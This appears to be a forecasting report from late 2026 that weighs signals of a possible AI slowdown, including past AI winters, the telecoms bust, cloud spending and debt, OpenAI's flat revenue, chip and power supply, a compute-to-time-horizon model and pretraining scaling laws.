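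By 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation from the start, was arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. A program would need general knowledge to determine that the pen in "the box was in the pen" must be an enclosure, not a writing tool. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US agencies had asked for advice, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive. It also found no shortage of human translators. The US government then withdrew most of its funding for the field for more than a decade.

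In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that results had fallen far short of the promises, mainly because of combinatorial explosion: each added element multiplies the possibilities a program has to search, so methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. The council withdrew support from most British AI groups, and substantial work continued at only a few universities. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which put £350 million into information technology, including AI.

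US military funding also became harder to get in the 1970s. The defence research agency DARPA began spending about $3 million a year on speech recognition in 1971. In 1976 one of the resulting systems, Harpy from Carnegie Mellon University, met the programme's main goal by understanding a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with roughly 95% accuracy. But it could handle only a narrow range of sentences and worked far more slowly than people talk, and DARPA did not fund a successor programme.

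The last AI winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment's XCON, which checked orders for the company's computers, was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Governments also invested. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, and Japan put more than ¥50 billion into its Fifth Generation project. But expert systems were costly to keep up to date and made absurd mistakes outside their narrow subjects. The market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI programs, had been worth about half a billion dollars a year. It collapsed in 1987, by which time ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less. DARPA's new head of computing research cut AI funding at about the same time.

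Some researchers had seen this coming. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's autonomous vehicles had failed, Japan had given up, every start-up had gone under and researchers were renaming their projects to get money. The actual decline was milder, but the Lisp machine market collapsed only three years later. The panel had noticed a gap between what the public expected and what researchers privately thought their systems could do. Company sales, which were still rising, would not have revealed this gap.

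Funding fell mostly because progress had disappointed. In machine translation, Bar-Hillel's argument came six years before the ALPAC report. Customers found the limits of expert systems before funders withdrew, although Lisp machines lost their market because ordinary computers had improved. Britain was closer to the opposite case, in which funding cuts slow progress. In 1973 researchers in Edinburgh had a robot, Freddy, that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car, and the project ended after the funding cuts. Inexpensive research continued even during AI winters. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, small groups developed the neural networks and statistical translation methods that later replaced expert systems.

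Funding was thus mainly a lagging indicator in these cases. It is probably a leading one now, because the best models depend much more on compute than the programs of the 1970s did. A researcher who lost a grant in 1975 could keep developing ideas on a shared university computer, but a company without funding in 2027 could not train a model that needs tens of thousands of chips. Withdrawing money may therefore slow progress more today than it did in the AI winters. However, a single report could end most of the funding in 1966 or 1973 because the money came from a few agencies, whereas AI companies now also have customers, shareholders and lenders.

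### The telecoms bust

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel, because companies borrowed heavily to build infrastructure ahead of demand. WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, found that traffic was doubling about once a year. According to the trade association USTelecom, capital spending by US broadband companies fell from $118 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2003. WorldCom and its rival Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

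Internet capacity nevertheless kept getting cheaper. William Norton, who tracked wholesale prices in the US, put the monthly price of one megabit per second at $1,200 in 1998, $675 in 2000, $75 in 2005 and $5 in 2010. The price fell by 25% a year before the bust, 36% a year in the five years after it and 42% a year in the five after that.

The underlying technology did slow down. In the late 1990s the capacity of the best commercial systems for sending data through a single fibre nearly doubled every year, but from the early 2000s it grew by only about 20% a year. The bust was probably only part of the reason. Engineers had been adding wavelengths of light to each fibre, and by then they had filled most of the range that amplifiers could handle. Prices could still fall quickly because companies had laid far more fibre than they were using, and investors who had bought bankrupt networks for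 a fraction of their cost could sell capacity cheaply.

An AI bust might resemble the telecoms bust, with compute getting cheaper and more people using AI while the best models improve more slowly. But the leftover equipment would be useful for less time, since servers last about six years and fibre in the ground lasts decades. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, thinks data centre investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of its November 2026 financial stability report. The Federal Reserve added that strong cash flows had limited the largest cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year.

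The report also describes circular financing. Chip makers guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers have pledged as collateral, and often invest in those customers. Telecoms suppliers such as Lucent similarly lent customers the money to buy equipment. This financing can make a supplier's sales look healthy until its customers run out of credit.

### Spending and borrowing in late 2026

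Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second, according to Fitzgerald. They expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion for the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, only descriptions such as "increase significantly" (Google) and "meaningfully more" (Amazon). Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

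Spending $1 trillion would be 35–39% more than in 2026, so even this forecast implies much slower growth than the recent 84%. A quarter without growth may come sooner. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves at most about $225 billion for the fourth quarter, possibly less than they spent in the third. The comparison is rough because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while the quarterly total includes some leases. If a flat quarter is reported in early 2027, comparing it with the guidance would help show whether the companies had cut spending or had already planned that level.

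In October, Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Spending delayed by late deliveries can look like spending cut for lack of customers, although the delay also means less compute in the short run.

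The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own income. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the largest cloud companies' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029, as investment grows more slowly and income rises. Brill manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt.

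They have borrowed to fill the gap. Issuers worldwide sold $599 billion of AI-related debt between January and late November, up from $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. The Fed counted more than $680 billion by October. The two totals use different definitions, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains, so the lower November figure does not mean that borrowing fell.

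Besides their formal debt, seven large technology companies have more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started yet and over $2 trillion in purchase contracts and guarantees, according to Fed figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg 2026). These commitments make spending slower to fall, because a company that wants to stop building may still have to pay. They could also make a fall more disorderly, since it is hard to know who would bear the losses.

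So far, lenders have become more selective about particular AI deals but are still financing the build-out as a whole. Yields on bonds for US data centre projects had reached 7.2% by late October, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. Investors had sold off the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and insurance against default by Meta or Oracle had become much more expensive. But interest rates were rising in general, with some US government bonds yielding more than at any time since 2002, so a better measure is the spread, the extra yield that a borrower pays over government debt. Brill puts the spread at a little under 0.8 percentage points for financially sound US companies as a group, and says the large volume of AI debt has not moved it. Oracle's spread has widened, however, and lenders increasingly want faster repayment and finished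 buildings as security.

Much of the money spent on AI goes to Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Because this revenue is largely other companies' capital expenditure, it mostly confirms the spending figures and provides little separate evidence that people want to use AI.

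Stock market investors also funded Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever. An ordinary new site takes about two years to produce a new model, so some of that money could be supporting new models by the end of 2028.

### OpenAI's flat revenue

The clearest negative sign at the end of 2026 is OpenAI's revenue. Its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. The figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

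Annualised revenue projects a year's revenue from a shorter period. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds what it earns from active subscriptions to an estimate of a year's usage fees based on recent use. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. The measure reacts quickly to change but is easy to misread. In August, newspapers put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $68 billion, and on 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that it was approaching $50 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 5.5%. But the business had not shrunk, since the higher figure included partners' gross revenue and the lower one was net, according to a source cited by Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

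The recent lack of growth is different because it is measured against the company's own recent past. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue rose by 77% during the third quarter, or about 21% a month. (Landymore gives growth of 50% between the second and third quarters, perhaps because that figure compares quarterly averages.) Revenue was 20% below plan, which implies a November target of about $62 billion. OpenAI had therefore already expected growth to slow to roughly 12% a month, but revenue did not grow.

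This could mean that demand for AI is weakening. Landymore reports that customers have not increased their spending on OpenAI's products, as we would expect if companies had tried AI agents and found them less useful than they hoped. If demand is weakening, other AI companies should soon report the same problem.

The other possibility is that customers are moving to competitors. Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Forlini also cites OpenRouter data showing that Google's new Neon model is gaining market share. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic is particularly strong among business customers. It reported annualised revenue of $65 billion for July, according to CNBC, so it could have accounted for OpenAI's entire $12 billion shortfall by growing less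 than 20%.

Customers switching to competitors seems the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it has gaps. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 only in November, so the model's reception can't explain a flat October. OpenRouter's users can change models with little effort, which makes them a poor guide to large companies with long contracts. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's grew by 48%, but those figures cover July to September, when OpenAI was still growing fast too. No public figure yet shows what the rest of the industry earned in October and November. The results that cloud companies publish in early 2027, together with Anthropic's, should settle much of the question. Continued growth in their combined AI revenue would mean that OpenAI has lost customers to them, while flat revenue would mean that the problem is demand.

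Even a loss of customers could affect the wider build-out, because OpenAI has large contracts with suppliers such as Oracle. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and the *Financial Times* reports that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. But OpenAI holds $130 billion, according to an unnamed person with knowledge of its finances who spoke to *Fortune*, and that would last almost three years at the current rate. If OpenAI eventually had to give up computing capacity, a growing competitor might take it over, leaving total compute almost unchanged.

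### Weighing the financial signals

On Friday 4 December, after the report on OpenAI, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%. Investors were also reacting to a Senate hearing the day before, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was about demand for AI. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned less than two weeks later, had testified at the hearing. Anthropic's shares barely moved and stood 45% above their offer price, which fits switching better than a general loss of confidence. AI shares had already dropped in October over a difference in accounting. That month, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, also fell almost 13% in a day, largely because of weak results in its search business, according to Chittum. Signals that appear this often while models are improving quickly have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A fall in share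 prices would become informative if it lasted long enough to stop companies from raising money.

Revenue is more informative if it is measured across the whole industry. Even then, it can fall while people use AI more than ever, because competition has driven prices down. Financing terms affect companies' plans more directly, since a company that cannot borrow has to scale back. Capital expenditure is the most informative of the four because it pays directly for compute, and companies' guidance for the coming year gives some extra warning. But if chip prices rise, companies can spend more without getting more compute.

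| Signal, most informative first | Reading that would suggest a slowdown | Lead time | What can mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Two or more of the four largest cloud companies plan to spend no more next year than this year | One to five years | Late deliveries, timing of leases, cheaper chips, a deliberate pause | Up 84% in a year; further increases planned for 2027 |
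| Financing terms | Spreads widen sharply even for the strongest borrowers, and companies cancel bond sales | Slightly longer than for capital expenditure | A general credit squeeze, too many bonds sold at once | Stricter for riskier borrowers; record borrowing continues |
| Revenue | Combined revenue of AI companies and cloud divisions stops growing for two quarters | One to three years, through its effect on funding | Customers switching supplier, price cuts, changes in accounting | Flat at OpenAI for two months; cloud revenue growing fast up to September |
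| Share prices | A fall that lasts for months and prevents companies from raising money | One to three years, but with many false alarms | Trouble at one company, interest rates, legal or political news | Sharp falls in October and on 4 December; Anthropic well above its offer price |

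## Chips, electricity and data centres

Investment improves AI models only after companies turn it into working chips, so it is worth measuring the chips as well as the spending.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023 as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

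The total stock of chips responds more slowly than sales do. It grew an average of 3.3-fold a year from 2022, about threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate. It is already close to that rate, so most of the effect of the 2023 boom has passed.

The capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than computing power, by 4.6-fold in the same year, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The reason is that a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

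Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read in about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack can serve hundreds of users with each read of the parameters, but it has to read each user's stored text separately. An agent working on a large piece of software may have to keep track of 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in Epoch's example of ordinary use. Epoch estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second for the short requests, but only 500 million for the long ones.

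Memory speed has grown 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, a difference too small to explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from linking more chips into one system and from calculating with 4-bit numbers, which Epoch's 8-bit measure of computing power leaves out. The gap may not last, since arithmetic becomes the limit once memory is fast enough. For now, the gap matters for training too, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, as an agent does.

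### A model of compute and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used to train the model. A measures the quality of the algorithms, so it doubles if a new method achieves the same result with half the compute. The function F converts the product of A and C, called effective compute, into a time horizon.

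The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ determines how much additional experiments help. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising and its growth rate would sink towards zero. The growth rate can stay constant only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

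growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Progress in algorithms therefore also depends on compute in this model. At current growth rates, most of the adjustment takes only months.

Suppose experiments and training runs each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and so, in proportion, does A. The last step concerns F. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which in this model is possible only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produced the same percentage increase in the time horizon. The result is

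growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and its doubling time doubles.

The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits research. This assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving algorithms on a fixed set of chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems could increase research labour much faster than hiring does.

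The steady trends are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Compute growth hardly changed during the period studied, so the data do not show what happens when it does, and anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit the trends about as well.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of the model. Among AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same for every family. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed for different starting levels, a single slope explained 91% of the variation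 in 30 data points.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the largest too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. At the estimated slope of 0.454, ten times as much training compute, with unchanged algorithms, makes the time horizon a little under three times as long. This supports the first equation fairly well, but the evidence comes from only two model families, both released before reasoning models, and it doesn't test the second equation.

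Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own 2025 projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays are much longer. A one-week horizon, for example, would arrive seven years late instead of two.

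### Why time horizons have not slowed

Since 2023, annual growth in chip sales has slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold, or from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. Under the model, this halving would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to almost 14, but measured doubling times have shortened to about four months.

Delays account for some of the discrepancy. Chips start work one or two quarters after they are sold, and developers then need months to train and test an AI model, so the boom of 2023 was probably still helping new AI models in early 2025. Growth in the total stock of chips also fell only from 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, which in the model would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to just under nine months. But sales growth had already fallen by 2024, so the effect should have appeared in AI models released in 2026, and delays can't explain an acceleration.

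Chip sales are also a poor guide to how much compute any one developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. OpenAI's computing power could therefore grow faster than the world's supply. It rose about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). More recently, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power grows faster than spending.

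However, much of the new compute serves customers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* cites an estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to inference (running finished models). In 2025 the share was roughly half. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold that year, but the share used for research fell from three quarters to half, so research compute only tripled. In the period Whitfill and colleagues studied, OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. The model would therefore have predicted hardly any change in OpenAI's doubling time in 2025.

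Anthropic's compute may be growing about fivefold a year, after adjusting for better chips. Even if research kept a constant share of that compute, the predicted doubling time would be about five months. Counting the compute developers actually use therefore removes the predicted slowdown, but explains at most part of the speedup.

Better algorithms could explain the rest. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, a doubling time of 129 days would require algorithms to improve about 15-fold a year, which is within that interval. Alternatively, training in reasoning may have changed F, so that compute now lengthens the time horizon more than it did for Llama and Qwen. The timing fits. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,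 point out that scores on the ECI began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

AI may also be doing more of the research. In the version of the model that includes researchers, using the same estimates for OpenAI, research labour would have to grow almost tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold to make up for a fall in compute growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold. No company can hire that fast, but AI agents might supply the extra labour. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But spending on agents is an unreliable measure of useful research, and more agents help less if they have to wait for chips to run experiments.

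METR attributed most of Anthropic's speedup to AI and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But Globaia notes that METR changed its view on bottlenecks several times during the study, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Better algorithms and AI research seem to be the main reasons time horizons grew faster while chip sales slowed. Public data can't separate their effects, partly because AI systems may have found some of the better algorithms.

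The fall in chip growth after 2023 has therefore been a false alarm so far, but it may matter more later. In an example from Epoch, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total supply. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can hardly outgrow the supply. They may reach that point sooner. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Once their share can barely rise, sustaining fourfold growth would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Growth in the top developers' compute will therefore probably slow between about 2028 and 2031 unless AI starts to transform the economy.

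### Physical bottlenecks

Compute can grow more slowly because suppliers can't deliver more or because customers don't want more. Chip rental prices help distinguish the two, since a shortage pushes them up and weak demand pushes them down. Short-term rental prices had risen more than 40% from their low in February, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, so supply was the constraint in 2026.

#### Memory and packaging

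An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them into one unit. Epoch AI found that the supply of memory and packaging limited production in 2025, while processors were easier to get. Because a chip cannot ship without its memory, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses expected memory shipments to project chip production through 2027. Memory makers' shipments and forecasts are therefore the figures to watch. If shipments flatten while memory prices rise, chip production will soon be constrained too.

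Chip supply could still become a bottleneck. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres. An earthquake or a blockade could cut supply with little warning, and quarterly figures would not show it in advance.

#### Electricity and buildings

The largest data centres need roughly a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Developers have to obtain a grid connection or generate power on site, and transformers and gas turbines can take years to arrive. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) nevertheless counts 60 GW of data centres under construction and forecasts that more than 50 GW will be completed in 2027, about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024.

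SemiAnalysis has identified more than 24 GW at just 40 sites due in 2027, most of them more than half finished. The investor Brad Gerstner's forecast of only about 25 GW therefore leaves almost nothing for the hundreds of other sites in advanced construction. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its own forecast, so it has an interest in that forecast being trusted, but outsiders can check large buildings by satellite. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* does this, and shows that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

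The best early indicator is how many gigawatts of data centre capacity start construction each quarter. American cloud companies started more in 2026 than in any previous year. A fall would affect the supply of compute about two years later, because even the fastest large sites take most of that time to build. Finished buildings can also stand empty if chips run short, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

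#### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) lists local opposition, AI's demand for electricity and Democratic control among the new political risks to data-centre approvals.

Most of these votes will probably move data centres more than prevent them, because a developer turned away by one town can apply in another. State governments could do more to stop construction. SemiAnalysis expected 13 states to receive 70% of the US capacity planned for 2028, and ten of them were electing governors that day. Nine candidates for governor wanted a pause on new data centres (Linford, 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*). Most sites due in 2027 are well under way, so any effect would appear from 2028. The gigawatts of planned capacity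 that developers cancel without finding another site would be a much better measure of lost compute than the number of lost votes.

#### Export rules

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies can use domestic chips instead, but Epoch AI estimates that one of the country's largest data centres, which runs on Huawei chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

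Tighter export rules would slow Chinese developers, but not necessarily the best models in the world, which come from American companies. About 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, Bogaart and colleagues report. Chips that Chinese companies can't use may go to American companies instead. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, so a chart of open-weight models could show a slowdown caused by export rules even if AI progress in general hadn't slowed. Smuggling weakens the rules. Trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share of world compute, including what its companies rent abroad, is the figure to watch.

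### Compute as a signpost

Research compute at the leading developers is more informative than chip sales, but outsiders usually have to estimate it from annual disclosures and spending. Even when total compute is rising, a growing share of compute going to inference could mean that developers see less to gain from training, or that customers are paying well for existing models.

The thresholds below follow from the proportional model. Twofold growth in research compute would imply a doubling time of about a year. If chip sales grew 1.6-fold a year, down from 2.5-fold today, that would be another halving of the growth rate in logarithmic terms. Four quarters is long enough to rule out most lulls between chip generations.

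| Signal, most informative first | Reading that would suggest a slowdown | Lead time | What can mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute at leading developers | Less than twofold growth a year at two or more of them | About a year | A temporary shift towards serving customers, incomplete disclosure, a deliberate pause | Roughly tripled at OpenAI in 2025; Anthropic's total compute spending growing fourfold a year |
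| Computing power of chips sold | Less than 1.6-fold growth a year for four quarters | One to two years, longer while leading developers can increase their share | A lull between chip generations, delays in recording sales, export rules | Growing 2.5-fold a year, with no significant further slowing |
| Memory shipments and construction starts | Either one falls for two quarters in a row | One to two years for memory, two to three for construction | Customers using up stocks, projects moving elsewhere | Memory scarce; construction starts at a record |

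## Pretraining: does more compute still make better models?

More chips and electricity lead to better models only if training uses them well. Researchers can check this fairly precisely in pretraining, because the loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute grows.

### The scaling law

In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that errors fell predictably as they added data and computing power, whether a system was learning to recognise images, transcribe speech or generate language. OpenAI researchers noticed the same trend in 2020 and coined the term "scaling laws", as TIME recounts. A widely used version comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

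L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β.

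Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Researchers at Epoch AI later found problems with these estimates, but they are good enough to show the shape of the curve. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, its size adds 0.083 to the loss and its data adds 0.163, so its loss is about 0.25 above the floor. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model ten times as large with ten times as much data needs 100 times the compute. Its loss would be about 0.12 above the floor. Another hundredfold increase in compute would reduce that gap to about 0.06.

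Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves the remaining gap, so equal reductions in loss need ever larger multiples of compute. Starting from Chinchilla, reducing loss by 0.05 takes about 4.5 times the compute. The next 0.05 takes another 7 times as much, and the one after that another 16 times, so the three steps together multiply compute by about 500.

### Diminishing returns and broken laws

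These diminishing returns are part of the law, and they don't have to slow progress over time if compute keeps multiplying. When compute grows fourfold a year, it takes a little over three years to rise a hundredfold, and each hundredfold rise halves the gap to the floor. If compute grew only twofold a year, halving the gap would take almost seven years, even though the law still held.

The law would be broken if large models had a higher loss than it predicts for their size and data. Developers can test this because they fit the curve to small training runs and extrapolate it before paying for a large one. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the gap between the loss and its floor falls in a nearly straight line as compute rises, so the line would flatten if the law broke. A disappointing new model doesn't by itself show that this has happened. With the numbers above, the law predicts that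 ten times the compute will cut the gap by 29%, and users might hardly notice the difference.

Scaling laws also don't directly predict how useful a model will be. The loss could fall as expected while the model gets better mainly at predicting things that nobody needs.

### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better than earlier models at coding. Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic had delayed its largest model,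 Claude 3.5 Opus.

The companies mostly denied a problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that it had seen no deviations from scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been predicting a wall since 2022, thought the reports proved him right. Most of these people had a stake in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors, whom a slowdown could have scared off. Sutskever had just founded a company with much less compute than its rivals, so he stood to gain if compute mattered less.

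TIME also quoted Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who gave two reasons for caution. First, people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected so much of the next models that even good ones might disappoint them. Second, GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and come out 33 months later. Another increase of that size might take a million chips, more than any existing cluster had. Nobody had trained such a model yet, so the lack of one could not show that the scaling law had failed.

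OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company called it its largest model yet and emphasised its broad knowledge and natural conversation. But it did worse than smaller reasoning models at mathematics and coding, and it cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from its API that July. Many commentators took GPT-4.5 as further evidence that scaling up pretraining no longer produced large improvements.

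*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were basing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall". US reporting rules, for example, applied to models above a threshold of training compute.

### Running out of text

One proposed explanation for the wall was a shortage of text. According to the formula, if DeepMind had found only 1.4 trillion tokens, a larger model could have removed at most the 0.083 of extra loss that came from Chinchilla's size. Two thirds of the gap to the floor would have remained, however much compute DeepMind used.

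In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the world's high-quality text, such as books, news articles and scientific papers, by 2026. Two years later they revised the forecast, estimating the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expecting models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models about as well as books and papers, so much more text counted as usable. They had also found that models learn almost as much from text they see up to four times as from new text.

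Better use of existing text has also helped. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models, combining model designs published in each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations), millions of times fewer than the leading models, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

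Forecasts of a text shortage are weak evidence of a slowdown unless they account for repetition, filtering and text written by AI. The original forecast predicted a shortage in 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster this year than at any time in the previous three years.

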